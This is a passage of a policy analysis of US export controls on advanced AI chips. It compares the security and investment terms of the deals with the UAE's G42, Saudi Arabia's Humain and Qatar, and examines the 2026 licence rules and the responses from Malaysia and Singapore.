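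Microsoft and G42 backed the investment with an assurance agreement negotiated with the American and UAE governments. It bound both companies to follow American and international rules on trade and security. Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments, which made an American investor responsible for part of the enforcement. Microsoft's board seat let it see more of G42's business than an inspector could on a yearly visit, but Microsoft also wanted the partnership to succeed.

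G42 and Core42 then built what they call a "regulated technology environment", a set of physical and network controls on who can enter the data centres that hold American chips and who can access the machines remotely. It resembles the supercomputer security plans of the 1990s, except that the buyer runs the system. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports how Core42 presents these controls. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from companies with an interest in making them look good.

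### From 500,000 chips to a first batch

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. TRT World's *AI in spotlight as Trump heads to UAE* reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, though some American officials had security concerns and the terms could still change. G42 had sought about 100,000 chips a year for itself. According to the White House's summary, the UAE promised to bring its security regulations closer to America's, prevent diversion, and build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the UAE.

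G42 got no approval for six months. BIS first licensed American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in their own Emirati projects, and Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions". On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, allowing each to buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) quotes the department's plan to check compliance "on an ongoing basis".

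For G42 this was about a third of what it had wanted each year, but it was a lot of computing power. A GB300 chip performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 60,000. So:

$$35{,}000 \times 60{,}000 = 2.1 \text{ billion TPP}$$

The approved chips are equivalent to roughly 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the basic three-year cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for the whole country. This figure relies on the newer chip's 4-bit performance, which overstates its advantage because developers do much of their training with longer numbers, but the approval still exceeds the old cap when 8-bit performance is used.

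The first batch of chips reached G42 in May 2026, a year after the framework, Combs reports. Nobody has published its size. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes within the American government, and says Commerce reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the Emirates to deliver on their investment pledges. If so, a buyer could have met every security condition and still waited for its chips.

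### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS changed the export control status of the United Arab Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, removes the country from group D:4 and from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and adds it to A:5. Countries in A:5 are normally free of the destination-based licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the Emirates but exempted a list of approved recipients.

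The list of approved recipients includes Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on it. The others are eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot buy chips without a licence and pass them to an unlisted firm in Dubai. The rule does not limit how many chips approved recipients may buy.

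MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, is not on the list, but BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the Emirates. According to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, this is a sign that BIS may favour more Emirati companies through its licensing policy without formally listing them. Other governments would find this treatment harder to see and to ask for than a formal listing.

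A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no stated role. The decision is based on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The rule does not specify which guards, logs or customer checks would be enough, so an Emirati company cannot tell from it what to build before applying.

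Moving the Emirates out of D:4 also removed the country from the licence requirement that BIS was enforcing for the most powerful chips. To keep requiring licences for exports of these chips to the Emirates, BIS announced that it would continue to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement there, though it had stopped enforcing it against most of the world. The November 2026 rule rescinded the worldwide requirement and, as Holland & Knight explains, imposed a separate one on the Emirates.

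The law firms agree that the exemption is narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* counts only two approved commercial Emirati entities, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that BIS named the UAE in the regulations to keep the licence requirement for the less powerful class of AI chips. BIS expected the whole rule, which also eases trade in military and other goods, to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and the two approved companies are building the largest Emirati sites.

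### The demand that G42 become American

G42 and Core42 received places on the list for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. The rule's introduction says they will have to apply to stay on it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, but does not define a US company. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such language and did not know whether to take it seriously.

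G42 could try incorporating in an American state, selling a majority of its shares to American investors, or putting its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Before the rule came out, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Bloomberg reported exploratory talks on a sale in September. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

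The binding text makes the demand harder to interpret because it omits the phrase about US companies. Under a note to the list, both approvals "shall automatically expire" on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. The note makes no exception for a company that has moved its headquarters to Delaware. Even if G42 restructured completely, BIS would apparently still decide whether the approvals continued.

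EnterpriseAM's experts suggest that the deadline gives Washington a way out if problems arise, something to trade in wider economic talks, or a route to an American stake in the company. The political economist June Park, quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

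G42 has a commercial reason to resist American ownership. It sells "sovereign AI", meaning that a government can rent G42's computers and keep the legal control it would have if it owned them. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of the product.

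The demand for American ownership also differs from a security condition. A government assurance makes another state responsible for a company's conduct, while American ownership would put the company more directly under American law, which Washington might well find more reliable. But no other government is likely to regard giving up its leading AI company as good security practice, and neither the Saudi nor the Qatari announcement mentions anything similar.

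### Which controls still apply to G42

Just Security argues that G42 can now buy as many chips as it likes "without the security conditions" Commerce had imposed on earlier shipments. It adds that the limits on remote use by Chinese customers came from export licences and so ended with them. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate. According to Combs, Core42 says that the upgrade strengthens security and that the controls under the assurance agreement and the regulated technology environment remain in place.

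The critics have the stronger argument about the licence conditions. Without a licence, BIS has nothing to attach a condition to, and the entries for G42 and Core42 contain a name and an authorisation but no duty to guard a site, screen customers or file reports. Even the conditions on the first batch may have lapsed, because a general provision of the export regulations releases buyers from licence conditions once they could receive the same goods without a licence.

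Outsiders cannot read the assurance agreement, so they have to trust Core42's account that its controls have not changed. Core42 may be right, since the agreement predates the 2025 licence and does not depend on it. G42 also has a strong reason to comply until at least April 2027, because BIS will look at its record if it has to reapply. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, raised a more basic objection, that the Emirates' help against Iran does not show that they can keep a data centre secure.

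The argument about remote access has changed since July because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added its data centre control to Part 744 of the regulations in November. Part 744 covers dangerous users and uses, and under the rule, a place on the list has never overridden its controls. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located", and Legal 500 confirms that the Emirati approvals do not override it. The control therefore applies to G42, Core42 and the American companies on the list.

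In practice, G42 can no longer rely on its licence-free status to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other D:5 countries. The threshold of 12 million TPP equals only about 200 GB300 chips, less than 1 percent of the quantity approved for G42 in 2025. G42's suppliers must also be able to show who its customers are and who owns them. BIS also says an older control has always covered chips bought on behalf of a company from one of these countries, including chips in a data centre where that company is the main remote user.

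Just Security identified a gap in July, and BIS closed most of it four months later with a rule that applies to every country. The November control restores customer screening but contains little on physical security such as fences or guards, and it does not stop an approved company from renting smaller amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. BIS also warned governments that it may downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion, which matters to the Emirates because their status is now valuable.

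### War, investment and the Trump family

The introduction to the July rule praises the Emirates' export control system and notes that BIS keeps an officer in the country to monitor trade. It gives at least as much attention to military cooperation, citing the Emirates' "key role" in the American campaign against Iran. During the war, Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better treatment. They pointed to India, which had received better export status after becoming a major American defence partner in 2016.

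India's case suggests that a state can move to a better country group through a defence relationship, and that another state can cite this as a precedent. But the precedent is about rewarding allies, and it gives Saudi Arabia or Qatar no guidance on how to secure a data centre.

The Emirates have also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Just Security finds no new Emirati security commitments behind the July upgrade and no visible concessions over China or Russia, and concludes that Washington asked for very little. That conclusion may undervalue the military help, which Washington plainly wanted, but which does not prevent chip smuggling.

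Some Democrats suspect another motive. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. MGX used the company's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

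The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that he had not discussed Emirati chips with the Trump family or the company's executives. The timing and size of the payments are good reasons to investigate, but they do not show that anyone traded chips for money. The allegations still weaken the upgrade as a precedent. A government that wants the same treatment cannot be sure whether it needs better export controls, a war record or a business deal. A future administration would also find it easier to reverse a decision that looks bought.

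### What each side could withhold

The Gulf states have few alternatives to American AI chips. No rival's chips match Nvidia's best for training, and those from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Much of the software is American too. A year passed between the framework and the first delivery, which shows that Washington could make even a favoured buyer wait.

The UAE has bargaining power that ordinary chip buyers lack. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake, which both have influence in Washington, own shares in G42. Cutting off G42 would therefore hurt some powerful American companies, so a threat to do so is less credible than it would be against a smaller customer.

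The war has weakened demand for chips in the Gulf. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the Emirates in March, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of them. Just Security modelled the effect on the profits of a 100-megawatt data centre. Before the war, connecting one took about 22 months in the Emirates, compared with two years in the United States. Just Security then assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and a war insurance premium of 0.5 percent of capital spending each year. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the Emirates would probably earn less than one in the United States.

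The estimate depends on its assumptions, and satellite images show continued work on Stargate UAE, the large campus that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies. Still, a buyer that is no longer sure it wants to build places less value on access to the next shipment of chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia founded Humain in May 2025 with money from its sovereign wealth fund. Six months later, Humain received approval for the same quantity of chips as G42, in the same announcement. NDTV Profit reports that both approvals came under broader agreements between the United States and each government, with terms to prevent diversion of technology to foreign adversaries. People familiar with the talks would not describe the specific security conditions.

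Humain also promised publicly not to buy Huawei equipment. This is one of the clearer signs of a template, because G42 had earlier promised to drop Huawei. Both public promises came from the companies, however. Humain's is narrower than a government assurance to keep Huawei out of Saudi Arabia, and the country as a whole has not renounced Chinese technology.

The approval came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, when he raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. As with the Emirates, the pledge makes it hard to tell how much the security terms contributed to the decision. A trillion dollars is close to Saudi Arabia's annual output, and neither government has explained how it will count the spending.

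Humain received at least some of its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in December 2025, months before G42's first batch arrived. The November approval covered about 6 percent of the 600,000 chips Humain had once talked of over three years. Humain's plans include a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI, which would need far more chips than were approved. Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips fill a site of about 100 megawatts.

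The July upgrade did not include Saudi Arabia. Humain still needs licences, so BIS can set conditions on its shipments, which it can no longer do for G42's. The two companies started on what looked like the same terms, but G42 moved to a different system within eight months. Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the Emirates over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last, because both will want similar treatment. They seem likely to want it, but Saudi Arabia had not received it by early December 2026.

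### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a "Super Intelligence Partnership" with Qatar ("super intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI). The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 to American companies for data centres they operate in Qatar.

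The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compares Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 each approved for the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2025. This makes Qatar look more favoured than it is, because its figure covers about two years and includes chips for American operators, while the 2025 figures were single approvals for national companies. A better comparison is between Qatar's QAI, with 100,000 chips, and Saudi Arabia's Humain, which received nearly a third as many at 35,000. The Emirati company G42 has had no numerical limit since July.

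The units also differ. The 2025 approvals measured computing power in GB300 equivalents, so newer chips would use up the allowance faster. The Qatari announcement counts chips without saying which models qualify. Unless the full text is more precise, 300,000 chips delivered in 2028 could provide far more computing power than 300,000 delivered today.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) is the best public evidence that the agreements with the three Gulf states share a template. It says that "like prior deals with other countries in the region", this one contains rigorous security requirements, including on physical access, remote access and customer screening, and that BIS will monitor compliance. But it gives the security terms only two sentences, and the United States, as the supplier, has an obvious interest in making a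 new deal look as strict as the earlier ones.

American operators get two-thirds of Qatar's chip allocation, and the 2025 plan for the Emirates likewise left most of the chips to American companies. This makes security depend less on the host government. If Microsoft breaks the rules in Doha, American authorities can punish it in the United States, whereas their main sanction against QAI is to withhold further chips.

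Like its neighbours, Qatar had offered money. The announcement values a May 2025 economic agreement between America and Qatar at $1.2 trillion or more, part of it direct Qatari investment in America. It also mentions America's $2.4 billion trade surplus with Qatar. The department did not publish the agreement itself.

### The three agreements side by side

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
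| Volume | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in 2025; no stated limit for listed recipients since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain in 2025 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Recipients | Government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies without a licence; others with one | Humain, under licence | QAI (up to 100,000) and American operators (up to 200,000) |
| Site terms | Security conditions on the 2025 licences; none in the July list; G42's own controls | Security conditions on the 2025 approval | Physical and remote access requirements |
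| Customer screening | Required in effect by the November 2026 rule; earlier terms unpublished | Required in effect by the November 2026 rule; other terms unpublished | Required by the deal, and in effect by the November 2026 rule |
| Investment | $1.4 trillion pledge; matching data centres in the United States | $1 trillion pledge | Economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion |
| Publication | July 2026 rule in full; agreements and licence conditions unpublished | Announcements only | Announcement only |
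| Monitoring | BIS, with an officer in the country; Microsoft under the 2024 agreement | BIS, with regular reports required | BIS, on an ongoing basis |

The agreements seem to share the same broad categories of security terms. The US Commerce Department asks for guarded sites, limits on remote access, customer screening and reports, and does the monitoring itself. No international body checks compliance, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency does so for nuclear reactors. Every agreement has also come with large investment promises, which may be as much a part of the template as the security terms.

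The benefits to buyers have varied much more. The Emirates received a better country group and a list of exempt companies, Qatar received a total chip allowance for two years, and Saudi Arabia received a single approval. The Emirates' 2009 nuclear agreement entitled them to consultations if a neighbour obtained softer terms. In the chip agreements, the Emirates came first and have the best terms, and their neighbours are trying to catch up without any announced clause to help them.

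### Terms that other governments cannot read

The 2024 assurance agreement, the full text of the 2025 framework, the conditions on the G42 and Humain approvals and the Qatari agreement are all unpublished. Some of this secrecy is ordinary, because American law generally protects the details of individual licence applications and data centre owners have good reason to keep their security plans private.

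BIS could still publish a model list of conditions. In 1996 its predecessor listed 36 possible conditions for supercomputer sites, without revealing how any particular site guarded its machine. A similar list for AI chips would let a government such as Kenya's or Kazakhstan's start preparing its data centres and laws before it applied for a licence. At present it would have to ask American officials what the Gulf states agreed to, and could not check the answer.

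The three buyers have the same problem. Saudi negotiators cannot check whether Humain's customer screening is stricter than G42's, and Qatar cannot easily confirm that its terms are "like" earlier ones. This helps Washington, which can demand more from a weaker buyer and still describe the terms as standard. It probably helps the buyers in some ways too, because a government may accept intrusive inspections more readily if its public never reads about them. The unpublished conditions could therefore be stricter than critics assume.

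Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when terms have ended. The July rule publicly lifted the licence requirement for G42, but because the earlier conditions were never public, outsiders could not tell which duties ended with it. Core42 could also answer its critics without showing them the controls it said were still in force. If BIS renews G42's approval in April 2027 without publishing its reasons, other governments will know that the company met the requirements but not what those requirements were.

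## Trade clauses and chip licensing in Malaysia and Singapore

The Gulf states negotiated with Washington because they needed licences to buy AI chips. Malaysia and Singapore did not have this reason to negotiate, because before November 2026 BIS enforced no licence requirement on chips bought there by local or Western companies. Both countries built large data centre industries that also serve Chinese customers. China is also a major trading partner for both, so rules aimed at Chinese companies place heavy demands on them. The United States first wrote economic security duties into a trade agreement with Malaysia, using tariffs as the incentive, and later imposed chip licence requirements on both countries without an agreement.

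### A duty to match American measures

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Article 5.1 applies when the United States restricts imports from a third country, for example with a tariff, quota or ban, and considers the restriction relevant to its economic or national security. Malaysia must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. The measure is supposed to address a security concern the two countries share.

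Under Article 5.1, if the United States banned Chinese network equipment on security grounds, it could ask Malaysia for a similar ban. It could not use the article to make Malaysia copy the American chip controls, because those restrict exports. The next article, on export controls, bears more directly on AI chips because it commits Malaysia to cooperate on trade in sensitive technology. Malaysians argued more about Article 5.1, which is somewhat justified because it lets the United States decide later what Malaysia must do. A supercomputer security plan, by contrast, listed every duty before the buyer signed it.

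The United States signed an agreement with Cambodia on the same day and one with Indonesia in February 2026. Both contain a similarly structured clause, which makes it a template.

But the signatories were treated differently on chips. The State Department took Cambodia off its list of arms-embargoed countries twelve days after the signing, and in February BIS (2026) removed it from group D:5, the countries for which BIS presumes it will refuse chip licence applications. The timing suggests a wider bargain, though BIS said only that the change followed from the State Department's decision. Malaysia and Indonesia signed similar clauses and still ended up on the November 2026 list of countries that need chip licences. So did Singapore, which has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004. Signing a trade agreement seems not to have affected which countries were on that list.

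### Which agreements are in force

Malaysia's agreement is not in force. Its trade ministry said in February 2026 that ratification was pending, and VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* still describes the agreement as unratified in late November. The status of the Cambodian and Indonesian agreements is less clear, so neither is good evidence of a working commitment.

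The Malaysian agreement lost much of its purpose in early 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that the agreement was meant to limit. Washington then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it finds unfair. Malaysian goods have faced a 10 percent tariff over forced labour since 24 July. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed an 18 percent tariff over what it calls excess manufacturing capacity. A final decision is due in the first quarter of 2027.

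According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*, the rate could rise to 25 percent if the Trade Representative finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Washington is therefore judging Malaysia partly by an agreement that has no legal force yet. Malaysia does something similar when its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, insists that the United States promised a total rate of 19 percent and must honour it.

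Other partners face a similar threat. *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026), a Bdnews24 report, notes that the United States could raise Japan's tariff ceiling from 15 to 20 percent if Japan falls short on its commitments, including its promised investment. American complaints about Malaysia concern industrial policy, cheap financing and labour rules. Nothing public shows that the US Trade Representative is considering Malaysia's conduct on chips, but it could easily start to.

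### The sovereignty objection

Opposition politicians in Malaysia, including the former trade minister Azmin Ali, attacked the agreement soon after Anwar signed it. They argued that Article 5.1 would tie Malaysian trade policy to American security decisions and draw a neutral country into a dispute with China, its largest trading partner. The government replied that the duty applies only when both countries share the concern, that Malaysia would act under its own laws, and that it could leave the agreement.

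The article's wording gives the Malaysian government a reasonable case. If the United States restricted Chinese goods for reasons that Malaysia did not share, Malaysia could argue that it had no duty to act. But no neutral body decides whether the duty applies, and Washington controls the tariff that Malaysia would face for disagreeing. The critics were probably wrong that Malaysia would have to copy every American measure, but right that refusing could become expensive.

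### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its interim rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. A government with good contacts at BIS may therefore not have been talking to the people who made the decision.

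First, the rule requires a licence for AI chips, and computers containing them, that are sent to or transferred within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

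BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case. According to the National Law Review, it weighs American security interests, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. These factors are the closest the rule comes to setting conditions for governments. Malaysia can infer from them what kind of improvement would help, but they do not specify a law it must pass or a number of inspections it must allow. BIS presumes approval for destinations in groups D:1 and D:4 and for the Emirates, so a Saudi buyer formally starts from a better position than a Singaporean one.

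Second, the rule exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. Each month, the exporter must report the parties and their parents, the destination, and the chips' model, quantity and TPP. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one to do the same. The Qatari agreement also favours American operators, which Washington can punish more easily, but Qatar's government at least agreed to this preference. A Malaysian company whose security is as good as an American operator's has less reason to regard the arrangement as fair.

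### The limit on remote computing

Third, a control applies to data centres worldwide, including those of American companies abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, or just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks.

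A rough calculation shows what a company could do just below the threshold. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 758 of them ran for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform:

$$758 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 9.5 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is about a tenth of the $10^{26}$ at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a business or train a modest model, but one data centre below the threshold would need about ten years for a training run of $10^{26}$.

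The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres to stop companies avoiding the threshold by spreading work over several sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Renting through a company from another country does not avoid the control either. According to Holland & Knight, a data centre's customer can count towards the threshold if it trains models for a Chinese firm or supplies them to one.

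The control exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media, if the supplier files a report with BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so someone has to check which kind the customer is running.

Sales of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed a licence. Quartz (2026) linked BIS's May guidance on this requirement to concerns about Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia. Renting computing power was the obvious alternative for those companies. Data centres that were already providing them with large amounts must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

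BIS also put pressure on governments. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports or add companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Import restrictions would hurt exporters that have no involvement with AI chips, much as the tariffs would.

### Malaysia's permits and its missing records

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country, and exporters had to notify the authorities 30 days in advance. According to the Reuters report *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), these controls followed pressure from Washington. Bloomberg had reported earlier in July 2025 that the United States was drafting licence rules for Malaysia and Thailand.

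The permit may have bought time, but it did not keep Malaysia off the list sixteen months later. This weakens the case for acting early, though BIS could fairly answer that a permit is worth little without enforcement. The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia or passing through, so the government cannot use it to learn which companies brought chips in or who uses them. On 1 December 2026, Johari told Parliament that the ministry did "not even know who is importing these chips". According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, Johari has asked Washington for a list of importers so that Malaysian officials can record the equipment and monitor whether it leaves. BIS will soon have detailed records from licence applications and monthly reports, which the Malaysian government has to request.

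The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that in late November the ministry also had no details from operators about their Chinese clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, considers this understandable, since operators did not previously have to disclose such information and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators offer colocation, providing only the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines, and may not know who the final users are. Tan recommends a confidential reporting system.

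Malaysia is preparing a law to fill some of these gaps. Johari said on 12 November, four days before BIS released its rule, that data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many chips they import. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The chip disclosure will apply only to processors under American export controls, so operators would not have to declare Huawei chips.

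### What Malaysia promised and refused

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported on 18 November, two days after the announcement, that Malaysian ministers said the country would follow the new rule. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV "We will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets. Johari was still seeking clarification from Washington, and the ministry had not issued an official notice to operators.

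The government went further on companies that the United States has blacklisted. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia said that only two of them were Malaysian, not three as the United States claimed, but pledged to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the blacklisted firms. Malaysia has long said that it recognises only United Nations sanctions, so passing an American blacklist on to its own companies is a real concession, even if it does not call the measure a sanction.

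The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* reports that Anwar said on 1 December he would accept a condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. He would not accept similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies, which he said should be free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

The BIS rule does not contain the condition that Anwar described. It covers AI chips that enter Malaysia or change hands there, and the computing power that data centres sell, but it does not dictate where chips made in Malaysia must go. Anwar may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks, since he had also raised the matter with the US Trade Representative. Headlines about a Malaysian refusal therefore do not show that Malaysia is defying the new licences.

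Anwar compared the American condition to a Saudi oil investor requiring that oil produced in Malaysia go to Saudi Arabia for processing, and said that such terms were for private companies to decide. On this view, Malaysia lets an American supplier set conditions on its own investments, but the government gives no assurance that would bind everyone else in the country.

### Singapore's offer of inspections

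Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will help American officials carry out checks there. He said it will also act against businesses that use Singapore to evade foreign controls or that break Singaporean law. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a Head Topics compilation of other outlets' reports, quotes Wong as saying that the government wants to protect the country's reputation as a trusted business hub.

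Singapore can police server purchases partly through its own criminal law, under which a company that lies about a purchase may commit an offence regardless of American regulations. In February 2025, police and customs opened investigations into possible false declarations, including one into the cloud company Megaspeed. That June, Singapore accommodated an American check at the company's site.

Singapore's sales figures overstate its role. According to 2025 statistics, the country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only about 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Most went straight to other countries. Wong expected some effect on this trade but was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres. The government says it tracks how those chips are deployed. That would put it well ahead of Malaysia, but the only public evidence is the government's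 own statement.

On 17 November Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, also met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology. Neither government announced a new security obligation.

### What the licences might cost

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated on the day the rule took effect that Malaysia had the most to lose of any country in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, data centre operations are disrupted for six months, builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, and growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in 2027 is 0.19 percentage points lower. Even that would be a modest loss for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

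It seems small beside the amount invested. Data centre and cloud projects made up about 35 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (RM123.5 billion of RM350.4 billion). But approved investment may not have been spent yet, and much of the money goes on imported servers, which add little to Malaysian output. Amir also pointed out that Western companies dominate the largest data centres, and the American companies need no licence. Tan likewise expects delays to some projects but no fundamental change in demand.

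The estimate covers only the data centre business. A tariff of 18 to 25 percent would affect exporters across the economy, and Geoffrey Williams, an economist quoted by VietnamPlus, thinks semiconductors and electronics are now vulnerable too. Johari says the American investigation has left semiconductors out so far. Tariffs are probably a stronger threat to Malaysia than chip licences, though the licences are harder to bargain over because BIS controls each shipment.

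### Adoption and compliance under pressure

Malaysia is complying under pressure when it tells operators to obey the BIS rule. It did not help write the rule, and its ministers promised to follow it before clarifying what it required. The pledge on blacklisted firms is also compliance under pressure. In both cases, Malaysia is carrying out decisions that Washington made and can change at will.

The 2025 permit is closer to adoption, because Malaysia imposed the duty under its own law and its own officials administer it. But the duty and the planned disclosure of imports apply only to American chips. A government that considered diversion wrong in itself would have some reason to ask about Chinese chips too. Malaysia appears to want to protect its American supply, which is a good reason to have the rule but makes it likely to disappear if the American controls do.

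Laws adopted under foreign pressure can last. Malaysia based its chip permit on the Strategic Trade Act, which it passed in 2010 after a Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for the network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. The United States had pressed for tighter controls then too. The Act has remained in force under several governments, and Malaysian officials now treat it as an ordinary part of their trade system.

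Singapore has formally adopted less of the American rule than Malaysia has, but its cooperation may last longer. It investigates false declarations under laws that do not depend on BIS's list, and it wants to be known as a place where business documents can be trusted. The United States gets inspections and investigations even though Singapore has no duty to enforce American law. This arrangement requires capable police and customs services and good records, and Malaysia is still trying to find out who owns the chips.

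## Conditions on chip sales to China

In 2026 the United States pressed Malaysia and Singapore to help keep powerful AI chips away from Chinese companies. The same year, it licensed sales of older but still powerful chips to Chinese companies in China. China is an unusual buyer because it is the main target of the controls and also makes its own AI chips. It could therefore turn down chips that Washington had licensed, and it did so for most of the year.

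### The H200 announcement

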